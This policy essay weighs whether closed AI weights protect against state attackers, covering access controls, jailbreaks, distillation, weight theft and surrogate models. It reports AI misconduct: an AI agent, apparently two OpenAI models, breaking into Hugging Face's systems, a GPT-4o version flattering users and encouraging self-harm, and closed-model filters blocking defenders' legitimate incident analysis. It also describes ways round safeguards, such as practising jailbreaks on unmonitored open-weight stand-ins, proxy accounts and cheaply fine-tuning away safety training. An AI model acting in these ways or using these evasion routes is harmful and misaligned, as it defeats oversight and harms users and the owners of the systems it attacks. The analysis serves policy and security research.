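# Do closed weights protect AI models against states that can build their own?

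## Closed weights, access controls, state attackers and surrogate models

The companies behind the most capable AI models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, mostly keep the trained models on their own servers and sell access over the internet. Customers send requests and receive answers without getting a copy of the model. Other developers, such as Meta in the United States and DeepSeek and Alibaba in China, have published models that anyone can download and run. Companies keep models closed partly to protect their investment and partly for safety, since a model that can find flaws in software is as useful to an attacker as to the software's owner.

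People disagree about how well closed weights protect against governments. Critics say a well-resourced state can train its own model, copy the closed model's abilities from its answers, or steal the model itself, so closed weights stop only weak attackers. Defenders reply that all of this takes time and money, and that the state may end up with a worse model.

### What the weights are and what their holder can do

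A model's weights are a very long list of numbers that determines how it turns an input, such as a question, into an output. According to NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, they encode what the model has learned in training. Copying the finished weights costs almost nothing, but training is expensive. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 experts.

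A model is closed-weight if its developer keeps the weights private and open-weight if anyone can download them. "Open source" is a stricter term that also requires the training data and code, which most developers who publish weights withhold. The weights matter most for risk. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that licence terms are hard to enforce. They give the example of Meta's open-weight models, which the Chinese military allegedly used although the licence forbade it.

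Closed models differ in how much access they give outsiders. Some have no outside users, and some can be used only through a single app. Many have an API, which lets other programs send requests to the model and receive its answers. A few providers also let customers fine-tune a model, or train it a little further on their own examples, while the weights stay on the provider's servers.

Someone who holds the weights can run the model on their own computers, where the developer can't see the requests or the answers. Any filters that came with the model are separate programs, which *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) calls trivial to disable. The holder can also retrain the model, compress it, merge it with another model, or give copies to anyone.

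A model's refusals of dangerous requests come from a late stage of training and are stored in the same weights as everything else it has learned, so more training can remove them. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) collects studies that have done this. Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion weights, for under $200 of computing. Yang and colleagues did something similar with roughly a hundred examples. These models are old, and developers have since worked on making weights harder to tamper with, but Casper and colleagues still conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, and that developers can at most make this laborious.

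Some tampering is still possible through an API. Zhan and colleagues removed GPT-4's protections using OpenAI's own fine-tuning service. But a provider that runs such a service can inspect the training examples and shut the service down.

### The layers of access control

Every request to a closed model has to reach the provider's servers, so the provider can put checks, called access controls, around the model.

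Identity and location rules determine who may open an account. Anthropic bars customers in certain regions, including China. Its *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) extended the bar to any organisation more than half owned by companies from those regions, wherever it operates, because barred firms were gaining access through subsidiaries incorporated in other countries. Such rules are limited by how well the provider knows who is really behind an account.

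Usage limits cap how much one account can ask in a given period. They rarely matter to ordinary customers, but they matter a good deal to someone who wants to train another model on the answers, because the result depends partly on how many answers they can collect. An attacker can collect more by using many accounts, since the cap applies to each account separately.

Providers also filter requests and answers, in addition to relying on the model's own refusals, and can change these filters without retraining the model. In June 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with a set of classifiers, separate AI systems that check for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or about copying the model. When a classifier flags a request, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it instead. Anthropic set the classifiers cautiously, so they also catch some harmless requests, and reported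 that they trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions.

Attackers try to get past filters and refusals with jailbreaks, which are wordings or tricks that make a model answer requests it should decline. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours on Fable 5 in a bug bounty, which pays people for the flaws they find, without finding a jailbreak that worked on all kinds of requests. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic thinks it probably can't prevent jailbreaks completely, and aims to make them slow and costly enough that it can catch them before anyone uses them at scale.

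That aim depends on monitoring. Anthropic keeps all traffic on its most capable class of models for 30 days, partly to find attacks spread over many requests, none of which looks suspicious alone. When monitoring turns something up, the provider can ban the account, patch the filters or withdraw the model. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI models. OpenAI changed its closed model GPT-4o in April 2025, then restored the old version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users and encouraged self-harm. It could not have done that with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people download over 3 million times a month.

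The strictest control is to release a model only to selected users. Claude Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5, with some of the filters lifted. At its launch, Anthropic gave it only to organisations in Project Glasswing, its programme for defenders of important software. The programme had just grown from about 50 organisations to roughly 200, in more than 15 countries, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*. OpenAI likewise reserves unrestricted access to its cyber-capable models for vetted researchers and for government and corporate partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

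### Attackers by resources, and why states are so unequal

Whether any of these controls holds depends on the attacker. In its 2024 report on the theft of model weights, RAND, a US research organisation, sorted attackers by what they can spend on one operation. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints the definitions. "OC" stands for operational capacity, and the figures are rough upper bounds.

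| Category | People | Time | Budget | Typical operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with some security expertise | Days | $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers; untargeted attacks |
| OC2 | One, broadly capable | Weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Months | $1 million | Major criminal groups, industrial spies; also insiders |
| OC4 | 100, from several professions | A year | $10 million | Many state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies |
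| OC5 | 1,000, with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states |

Besides more money and people, an attacker from OC4 upwards has a state's legal cover and can intercept communications. At OC5 it also draws on infrastructure and access that took decades to build. The bug bounty on Fable 5 ran to just over 1,000 hours, whereas a hundred people working for a year put in well over 150,000. RAND adds that the budgets can mislead, because a state that has already paid for its tools and staff spends far less on the next operation than the full cost would suggest to an outsider.

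The categories grade operations, and a country can run operations at several levels. The most cyber-capable nations can run more than a hundred OC4 operations a year but only a handful at OC5. A state actor, meaning a government body or a group working for one, may therefore use anything from a small team to a thousand specialists, depending on how much the government wants the result.

RAND's scale also measures the ability to break in, not the ability to build a model. China can do both. RAND cites a former FBI director's remark implying that China has more than 175,000 hackers, and Chinese companies train models close to the best. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, performed about as well on several tests as OpenAI's o1, then a leading closed model.

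North Korea is a very different case. It allegedly spends $400 million to $800 million on cyber operations, which makes it a serious thief. But that entire sum might pay for only one or two leading models, leaving nothing for the hackers. Training also takes chips, data and experienced engineers. Most states have neither China's developers nor North Korea's hackers, but they can download the open-weight models that others publish.

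So a claim that closed weights do or do not stop "states" should specify which state. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, similarly objects that developers often describe the attacker vaguely when they test for misuse. Anthropic, for example, said in February 2026 that it could not rule out its Claude Opus 4.6 helping "moderately-resourced state programs" to develop weapons of mass destruction. Zhang proposes describing an attacker by six separate attributes: technical skill, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time horizon. This suits the question of closed weights better than a single scale because a state can be strong in one attribute and weak in another.

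A Chinese firm that copies an American model to sell a cheaper one is not a state actor in the sense used here. Anthropic argues that such firms should be barred anyway because Chinese law can compel them to share data and cooperate with intelligence services.

### Surrogate models and the four ways round closure

A state that cannot use a closed model freely may use another model as a surrogate. The surrogate can serve two different purposes.

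An attacker can use another model as a substitute that does the closed model's work, or as a stand-in for practising attacks on it. A substitute has to be good at the task the attacker cares about. An agency that wanted o1's abilities in early 2025, for example, could download DeepSeek's R1 and run it on its own machines without dealing with OpenAI. A stand-in can be much weaker, so long as it shares the target's flaws. An attacker can search for jailbreaks on a similar open-weight model, where nobody monitors the failed attempts, and then send only the promising wordings to the closed model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that flaws are harder to find on the closed model directly, because its provider controls and monitors use.

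The simplest way for an attacker to get around closed weights, without building a surrogate, is to use the closed model under a false identity. The attacker can go through a foreign subsidiary, fake accounts or a transfer station, which is a reseller that passes requests on while hiding who sent them. This gives the attacker the model's full capability wherever the filters allow it, but every request still reaches the provider's servers.

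In distillation, the attacker collects the closed model's answers and trains another model, the student, to imitate them. Developers do this legitimately with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. *Issue Brief* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, uses the term adversarial distillation for distillation done covertly, usually in breach of the provider's terms, and warns that the student can acquire the abilities without the safety measures. Attackers most want the reasoning traces, the step-by-step working a model writes before its answer. Providers now usually hide or summarise these traces.

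The US government says this is happening on a large scale. A White House memo of April 2026 cited "tens of thousands of proxy accounts", according to ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*. In September, three US agencies named six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba and MiniMax, and listed the American models each had targeted, The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reported. Money is unlikely to be the obstacle for a state. At Fable 5's launch price of $50 per million tokens of output (a token is a word or part of one), an OC4 budget of $10 million would buy 200 billion tokens, excluding the cost of input.

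In independent training, the state, or a company in it, trains a model from scratch or builds on open weights that someone else has published. Access controls cannot prevent this, because it does not require access to the closed model. NTIA's *Policy Approaches* makes the same point about proposals to restrict open weights in the United States, noting that the risk remains if other countries able to build such models release them.

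The last route is to steal the weights, which gives the attacker the closed model itself to retrain and run without monitoring. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* identified no confirmed public case as of December 2025, but RAND's experts warned that most advanced state operations never become public, so this is weak evidence that no theft has occurred.

### Four things "protect" can mean

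People who argue about whether closed weights protect a model often have different results in mind. The strongest is denial, where the attacker never gets the capability from any model. A weaker result is delay, where the attacker gets it later than it otherwise would. The usual measure of delay is the lag, the time between a capability appearing in the leading closed models and appearing in a rival's model.

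Keeping weights closed may also leave the attacker with an inferior copy. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports, in its account of the White House memo, that distillation lets foreign actors release models that "appear to match" American ones at a fraction of the cost. A model that appears to match on public tests can still fail at the attacker's particular task, so whether the copy is inferior has to be checked for each task. Finally, keeping weights closed may keep the attacker's use visible, giving the provider a record of the requests and a chance to act on them.

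In a hypothetical case, a closed model can find and exploit unknown flaws in the software that runs power stations. Its provider offers that ability to fifty vetted defenders and filters it out for everyone else. A foreign intelligence service uses disguised accounts to collect the model's ordinary programming answers, then trains a downloaded open-weight model on them. After fourteen months, it has a surrogate that can break into a power station.

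Closed weights have not stopped the service from getting a surrogate model, but it has waited fourteen months for one, and in that time defenders have repaired much of what the closed model found. The surrogate finds two flaws where the closed model finds ten, so the service still sends its hardest problems to the closed model, split into pieces that look harmless. The provider logs these requests and eventually links the accounts that sent them.

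If the service had stolen the weights instead, its copy would have found all ten, and the provider would have seen none of the requests. Even without a theft, the provider has to decide whether to ban the accounts once it has connected them. Banning them cuts off the service's access to the closed model, at least until it opens new accounts, but the provider can then no longer see what the service is trying to do.

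## The case that closed weights stop only weak attackers

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made the best-known version of this argument in a July 2024 public letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. He wrote that closing American models to keep them from China, as some people wanted, would not work and would only put the United States and its allies at a disadvantage. His reasons were that the country's adversaries are good at espionage, that a model fits on a thumb drive, and that most technology companies are far from secure enough to stop the theft. If models were closed, he expected a few large companies and the adversaries to have the best AI, while startups, universities and small businesses went without it.

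Meta was publishing its Llama models at the time. A year later Zuckerberg wrote that the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (Fortune, 2025). Meta then focused on models it could keep to itself and charge for, according to The Star's *Five takeaways from Zuckerberg’s 6,500-word manifesto on AI* (2026).

The argument came back in July 2026. Moonshot AI had just released Kimi K3, a free download that rivalled the best American models, and the Trump administration was reportedly considering a ban on Chinese open-weight models (Forlini, 2026, *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*). On 24 July, 25 companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and Mozilla, published an open letter against restrictions, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Microsoft's hosted version also lists OpenAI, Google and Amazon,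 and the letter had 235 signatories by early August (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*).

Most of the letter is about competition and customers' control over their own AI. On security, the signatories argue that closed models are not safe merely because they are closed, since they "can be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect", and that if attackers use advanced AI, defenders need models about as good. They do not claim, as Zuckerberg had, that foreign states will get the capability whatever American companies do.

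Zuckerberg returned to the subject on 10 August in an essay, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*. Nolan (2026) reported that Meta released it alongside Muse Glimmer, a family of open models small enough for a laptop. Zuckerberg now argued less about theft and more about a balance of power. He wrote that if everyone has superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, people and institutions can keep one another in check. He also wrote that AI companies copy each other's innovations within months, and he opposed restricting foreign open models.

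### The argument step by step

None of these texts sets out the whole argument. Pieced together from them and from writers on the same side, it goes like this:

1. Some states have the money, engineers and chips to build a model equivalent to the best closed ones, or the means to take one.
2. They will do so if the capability matters enough to them.
3. So closed weights withhold nothing important from these states.
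4. The costs of closure fall on researchers, small firms and the people who defend computer systems.
5. So the threat from states is no reason to keep weights closed.

The claim about motive is easy to accept for any capability with obvious military or intelligence value. The argument depends mostly on the claim about means, and in particular on the word "equivalent". China can certainly build a model, but that doesn't mean it can build an equal one at the same time. If it can't, closed weights do withhold something from it, at least for a while.

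Only theft would give a state both at once. This makes the argument in the 2024 letter stronger than most later versions, provided that theft is as easy as Zuckerberg said. But he gave no example of such a theft, and companies with weak security could improve it.

Later versions of the argument mostly rely on the claim that rivals catch up. In *Model Panic*, a defence of open models, the think tank R Street Institute asks whether restricting one provider controls a capability or only determines who gets it easily. Its main example is the first Claude Mythos model, which Anthropic released in April 2026 only to the defenders in Project Glasswing. R Street says that within weeks, two security firms, Vidoc and Aisle, had obtained comparable results from older open-weight models.

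Aisle's own account is more limited. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort reports that small open-weight models recovered "much of the same analysis" when given the flaws that Anthropic had showcased, but Mythos had already found those flaws. *Needles and haystacks* (2026), from another security firm, Semgrep, reports a harder test in which models had to search whole files. Three leading models and two open-source ones all failed to find two of the Mythos flaws without very revealing hints, which an attacker looking for unknown flaws would not have.

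Open models have improved since then. R Street reports that GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Zhipu released in June, came close to leading American models on tests of how well they find vulnerabilities. Kimi K3 became the first Chinese model to top the coding ranking Frontend Code Arena, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). These results make it plausible that a state can eventually get an equivalent model. But *Open Questions On Open Weights*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, still puts the best open models about six months behind the best closed ones.

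Some people who hold this view accept the delay but say it is worth little. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, an article against the US government's restrictions on those models, concedes that export controls buy time but adds that "friction is not safety". Zuckerberg cannot easily agree, because in the 2026 essay he calls even a two-month lead "incredibly valuable", supports export controls on chips because they have slowed foreign developers, and suggests that the US government might use new systems for a period before others can. He wants America to keep its lead by building faster, but a company that publishes the weights of its best model gives that lead away on the day of release. Meta avoided this problem when it released Muse Glimmer, because America's lead is not in laptop models.

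### A substitute that nobody monitors and everybody can download

The argument is stronger once a state has a surrogate on its own computers, because the surrogate is then outside every access control, including monitoring. Krikorian (2026), Mozilla's chief technology officer, makes this point in *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* against Anthropic's complaint that nobody can revoke published weights. Krikorian argues that the power to revoke comes from the API contract, so it applies only to a company's own customers, and the attackers Anthropic fears "were never customers".

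The last part of Krikorian's claim goes too far. The White House complained that outsiders had used proxy accounts to become customers while hiding who they were, and a provider can ban those accounts. But Krikorian is right about a state that has stopped using the closed model, because it loses nothing if it is banned.

Including states that cannot build their own model also strengthens the case. China and perhaps a few others have the means to build one, but a state like North Korea doesn't need to if Chinese developers publish theirs. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that a single open-weight release reaches attackers at every level of resources at once. A skilled team can also remove the safeguards and publish the result for those who could not do it themselves. So only one capable developer has to publish its weights for every state to have a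 copy, and American law does not directly govern the decisions of Chinese developers such as Moonshot.

This depends on Chinese developers continuing to publish. R Street itself notes that Beijing appears to be considering limits on overseas access to its most advanced models.

If North Korea has a strong model because Moonshot published one, then closed weights gave some protection until Moonshot published. The argument therefore shows that an American company adds little to the danger by publishing a model no better than those already available, but not that it can safely publish a better one.

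David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, saw no reason to limit American models "on tasks that Chinese models handle without issue", SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. His argument concerns what is usually called marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that small additions can build up to a large increase. Developers in two countries could take turns publishing models slightly better than the other's last, each truthfully saying that its own added very little risk.

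### Who bears the costs

The best-documented case of closed models hindering defenders comes from Hugging Face, which hosts open models and datasets. In July 2026 an AI agent broke into its systems and took thousands of actions over a weekend. To work out what had happened, staff fed the attacker's commands to leading closed models, whose filters mistook the requests for an attack and blocked them. The team switched to GLM-5.2 on its own machines and got through more than 17,000 logged events in hours instead of days, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Running the model locally also kept stolen passwords and other sensitive data inside the company.

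Sherman (2026) explains in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* that the intruder turned out to be two of OpenAI's own models. The episode is therefore evidence that closed models can do harm and that filters can hinder defenders, but not about what states can obtain. Hugging Face also says it is not arguing against safety measures on hosted models.

Closed weights leave other users dependent on a provider, and those users can lose access. When the US Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, both models went offline worldwide for 18 days, according to R Street. Researchers also need models they can take apart. In Axios's *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, said that losing Chinese open models would be a "big problem for doing research".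 Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) predicts that a British ban on those models would most hurt firms that cannot afford the large American developers' fees.

These drawbacks are real, but several of them come from banning open models or from filtering closed ones too crudely. A company that keeps its own weights private does not stop anyone from using GLM-5.2. Such a company could also have helped Hugging Face by lifting its filters for a vetted security team, though perhaps not fast enough during an attack. The drawbacks are therefore a good reason not to ban open weights, but a weaker reason to require Anthropic or OpenAI to publish theirs.

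US policy has made a similar distinction between open and closed weights. According to Ramaswamy and Perault's *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI* (2026), NTIA recommended in 2024 that the government monitor open weights without restricting them, and the Biden administration later left them out of an export rule. The same rule controlled exports of closed weights, as Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* notes. Officials evidently thought closed weights were still worth keeping from other countries.

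### Criminals and terrorists are a separate question

Even if every step of the argument holds, its conclusion applies only to attackers who could have obtained the capability anyway. Just Security distinguishes China, which may already have powerful closed models of its own, from smaller states and non-state groups, which may rely more on what others publish. Releasing a model's weights could therefore help a criminal gang a great deal even if it gave Chinese intelligence nothing new.

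In July 2026, Anthropic published a reply to the industry letter from its chief executive, Dario Amodei. His greater worry is that authoritarian governments will build stronger models than America's, and he calls it "irrelevant" to that danger whether they publish the weights. He also worries about misuse in cyberattacks and biological attacks, for which he thinks open weights may be riskier than closed ones.

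Zuckerberg argues differently about small attackers. He expects defenders to have more computing power than criminals, and sometimes better models. This is at least plausible in cybersecurity, because a model that finds a flaw can also help repair it. The argument is harder to make in biology, where Amodei fears that a capable model could help someone weaponise a virus quickly, while a defence would take years to produce and distribute. Zuckerberg would control dangerous materials and speed up the approval of treatments. He would also change course if harmful cases appeared, but by then the weights that caused the harm would already be on other people's computers.

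A familiar slogan says that if open AI is outlawed, only outlaws will have it, which treats weak attackers and states as the same problem. The reporter Tony Peng argues that a US ban would stop legitimate users while bad actors abroad downloaded the weights anyway. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, replies that most people get weights from sites such as Hugging Face and run them on rented servers, and that US law can reach both. This answers Peng reasonably well if the attacker is a gang renting servers from Amazon, but not if it is a government with its own data centre. MacCarthy concedes that dealing with facilities abroad would require international cooperation.

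### Commercial interests on both sides

Many of the people who make this argument would profit if it succeeded. Nvidia sells more chips when more organisations run their own models. Replit, a coding company that signed the letter, builds on other developers' models and told Forlini that it would welcome the pressure on prices. In his essay, Zuckerberg asks for chip controls that would hold back Meta's Chinese rivals and for the freedom to distil other companies' models, and Platformer observes that both would help Meta.

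The closed developers have just as much at stake. Krikorian cites Mozilla's estimate that open models do about a third of the world's AI work but collect around 4% of the money, so most of the revenue at risk from cheap open models belongs to companies that sell closed ones. Axios notes that these companies stand to gain from tighter scrutiny of open weights, and Sacks accuses them of wanting the government to remove their competition. Axios reported on 22 July that OpenAI was warning Washington about powerful open-weight models, and within days OpenAI had signed the letter defending them. A reader who discounts one camp for its motives has to discount the other too, which leaves the question of whether a state can get an equal model in time.

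## The case that closed weights still matter when states can copy them

Many people who want to keep weights closed accept that China can build or copy a strong model. Some of them think closed weights can still slow China down enough to matter, provided the US government also restricts chips and acts against copying. Others value closed weights because they delay criminals and terrorists from getting dangerous abilities, which leaves time to prepare. This group would use other means against governments.

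### Keeping China a year or two behind

Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) describes two scenarios for that year. In one, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese models and the lead is growing. In the other, Chinese models are only a few months behind. Anthropic thinks the outcome depends largely on two loopholes. Chinese developers get American chips by smuggling them or renting them abroad, and they copy American models' capabilities through distillation.

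Anthropic says only that a lead of 12 to 24 months "may be possible", and shows no calculation behind the figure. An estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, gives it some support. According to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, the institute estimates that America's advantage in computing power should put it about 13 months ahead, but that distillation erases about half of that lead. Stopping nearly all distillation might therefore bring the lead to the low end of Anthropic's range, but reaching the high end would probably also require a wider gap in chips.

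Anthropic's plan relies heavily on limiting access to chips anyway. Anthropic cites an analysis in which the Chinese chipmaker Huawei produces 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. A shortage of chips also makes copying less useful, because a developer still has to train the student model on the answers it collects. In the autumn of 2026, the US tightened its rules on renting chips abroad and Anthropic improved its defences against distillation. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reported that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind as a result. The two changes came at about the same time, so their effects are hard to separate.

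*Adversarial Distillation* (June 2026), by Daniel Remler and Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, explains why closed weights are not enough by themselves. American companies have spent heavily to prevent theft of their weights, but distillation requires only a model's answers. Once one Chinese developer has trained a model on those answers, others can distil that model, out of reach of any American provider. The copying also runs on American servers, which leaves Chinese chips free for other work. Remler and Hayum want American companies to share signs of extraction with one another, and they want the government to impose sanctions on transfer stations. They would also keep the chip controls, which limit how much copied material Chinese developers can use.

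Remler and Hayum worry about the Chinese state as well as Chinese companies. The Chinese military unit responsible for psychological warfare against Taiwan has worked with a Chinese firm on a system that uses a DeepSeek model. Remler and Hayum expect that a Chinese model as good at hacking as Claude Mythos would make break-ins by state groups faster and harder to detect.

CNAS cannot say how many months distillation saves China. To measure that, someone would have to train the same Chinese model with and without the copied data, and no outside analyst has the model or the data. Remler and Hayum infer that distillation must help, because companies in a highly competitive market keep investing in it. That is good evidence that it is worth the money, but a company might use it just to save on training data. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, the policy researcher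 Helen Toner (2026) judged that distillation clearly helps Chinese developers but is probably not the main reason they are so close behind. Some of their progress comes from their own inventions, and some may come from other kinds of theft. If she is right, even perfect enforcement against distillation would gain less time than CNAS hopes.

### What a month is worth when AI does AI research

Anthropic and CNAS value a few months so highly because they expect AI to do more and more of the research that improves AI. If AI improved at a steady rate instead, six months might not matter much.

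Suppose the leading developer's models gain one point of ability a month and a rival is always six months behind, which puts it six points behind. AI researchers then double the leader's pace. Six months later, the rival has only just reached the level at which the leader sped up, so it is twelve points behind. As long as the leader's pace keeps rising, the same six-month lag means a growing gap in ability.

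Anthropic also thinks a government could start using a new military ability, such as finding software flaws, within weeks. If so, nearly all of the delay before an attacker can use the ability comes from the lag between models, and defenders cannot count on bureaucratic delays to add another year.

Having more chips also becomes a bigger advantage once AI can plan and carry out experiments, because a developer can then use the chips to run AI systems as researchers as well as to run more experiments. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times as much computing power as its Chinese counterpart. That might make its research about 1.9 times as fast even if both had equally good models. The gain is smaller than 3.5 because adding researchers doesn't speed up research in proportion.

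Parrack's estimate weakens the case for closed weights in one respect, because an advantage in chips would survive even a complete theft of the model. The United States as a whole has about nine times China's computing power, so with equal models it could run about nine times as many AI workers, including several defenders for every Chinese attacker. But Parrack also calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can take it over by distilling models, stealing weights or copying research secrets. The United States would then have lost that lead, though its chips would let it build a new one.

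Faster AI research also gives a rival something better to copy. Anthropic complains that Chinese developers already use American models as tools in their own research. A model that speeds up its maker's research can do the same for a customer who uses it through a transfer station, unless the maker keeps the model to itself. ChinaTalk considers what would happen if American companies held back each new model for another six months. Chinese developers would lose about six months of new models to learn from, so the gap between the two countries might hardly change. Such a delay is much stricter than keeping the weights private, because paying customers would have to wait too.

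In August 2026 it was still unclear whether AI had begun to speed up its own progress. The Institute for Progress (IFP) found that Anthropic's tests put its Mythos models on a steeper trend than earlier models, while independent tests by the research group Epoch AI showed no change. IFP also said that fully automated research might only keep progress at its current rate, for example if good data ran short. A month later, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. That makes the argument that months matter much stronger than it was when Anthropic and CNAS made it in the spring.

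### Closed weights as a source of warning time

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Toner, who heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, gives a reason to keep the best models private that does not depend on holding China back. Toner observes that the most advanced model at any time costs more to build than the one before it, but once a model has reached a given level, the cost of reaching that level again falls quickly. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster today may run on a laptop with a good gaming chip a couple of years later.

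A government can therefore hope to limit who builds the most advanced models, but it cannot permanently prevent people from getting a particular ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needed less uranium every year. Inspectors would at first watch enrichment plants, but eventually they would watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains a little uranium.

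Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a dangerous ability first appearing in an AI model and models with that ability becoming widely available. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had already argued that controlling who gets AI becomes harder as more developers appear, and that societies should also learn to limit the harm from abilities that spread. During the buffer, infrastructure companies could improve their security and software makers could build the best models into defensive tools. Governments could screen orders for synthetic DNA and stockpile protective equipment.

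Toner supports keeping the best models private because it lengthens the buffer. Better testing lengthens it too, since people can't prepare for an ability they don't know about. So in her testimony, she wanted companies to disclose what their models can do and how much of their own research AI has automated.

The argument is about terrorists and other malicious groups. The buffer is shorter against a state, because an intelligence service can pay for an ability while it is still too expensive for a criminal gang. For example, an electricity company might have two years before criminals can run a model that finds flaws in its control systems, but only six months before a foreign government can.

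In August 2026, Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, made a similar point about a six-month lead. If the best closed models are safe and the open ones turn out to be dangerous, he wrote, the closed models have six months to warn people, prepare and work out a strategy. He was discussing AI systems that turn against people, and he says nobody yet knows how to make a model reliably safe. Six months' notice of a Chinese hacking tool would still be useful, because defenders could use the closed model to look for the flaws the tool would find.

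### Deterrence for superpowers, locked weights for terrorists

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes nonproliferation against terrorists and other rogue actors, and deterrence against other great powers. Nonproliferation here means tracking advanced chips, locking down the weights of dangerous models and building in safeguards. Toner points out that the paper does not offer it as a way to stay ahead of other great powers.

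"Superintelligence Strategy" describes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one superpower came close to building superintelligence, its rivals would be in danger whether it kept control of the system or lost it. They would therefore disable the project first, through covert sabotage, a cyberattack or, if necessary, a physical attack. Under MAIM, every government expects this, so none tries to build superintelligence alone.

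MAIM might work against a project that fills enormous data centres, but it is much less useful against a government that quietly uses a good model to break into computers. Such a government may need only a downloaded model and a modest number of chips, so its rivals have little to detect and even less reason to go to war. Fear of retaliation has not prevented such break-ins in the past. CNAS mentions two Chinese groups: Volt Typhoon, which got into American critical infrastructure to prepare for a later attack, and Salt Typhoon, which broke into large telecoms companies. Deterrence may still affect whether China ever uses the access Volt Typhoon gained.

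*Against racing to AGI* (2025), which criticises both racing and deterrence, raises another problem. If AI projects become very hard to sabotage, states are left with only the threat of a missile strike, and the standoff becomes dangerously unstable. Better protection for weights would add to this danger, because a spy who cannot get in to copy the weights probably cannot corrupt them either.

North Korea is hard to place in this scheme because it has no superintelligence project to sabotage, but its hackers are much more capable than a terrorist group's. A company that keeps its weights closed to protect them from rogue actors therefore still has to plan for a state's hackers.

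### Whether anyone uses the time

Firefox's developers are the best example of defenders using a lead. With access to the first Mythos model, they fixed more security flaws in April 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Anthropic. The April total was almost 20 times their monthly average for 2025.

Firefox had early access and people who could act on what the model found, but many owners of vulnerable systems have neither. Toner warns that overhauling security at infrastructure companies may be extremely difficult. A new technique might also make models that are already widespread much better at hacking, which would leave defenders no time to prepare. Closed access can also waste that time, since any defender the developer leaves out has to wait along with the attackers.

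Alexander doubts that governments will prepare. He thinks they hate to make sacrifices to prevent a danger before it arrives, then overreact once it has hurt someone. He can accept this for hacking, because he expects the first serious damage to bring a ban on open models long before the internet collapses. That reasoning works less well for states, because an intelligence service tries not to cause visible damage while spying and would keep its copy of the model after a ban.

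Anthropic concedes that China could also gain more by putting slightly inferior models to work faster in its economy and security services than it loses by being behind.

Amodei wants to use the time differently, by slowing development so that safety research can catch up. He thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn little about the risks from the weak models of the time. He now thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI, similarly wants America to build a lead over China and then use it to put safety first, according to GZERO Media's *The high-stakes race to control AI, with Ben Buchanan*.

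Repairing software doesn't use up the lead, because a company can build its next model at full speed while other people fix the flaws its last model found. Slowing down does, because it gives China time to catch up. China would perhaps gain less ground than one might expect, though, since its developers would have fewer new American models to copy.

### How large a lead would be enough

Amodei writes that American companies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, so he wants the lead to be as large as possible. Zilan Qian, a researcher at GovAI, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough. She reported in December 2026 that nobody had a clear answer and that their policies suggested "the larger, the better".

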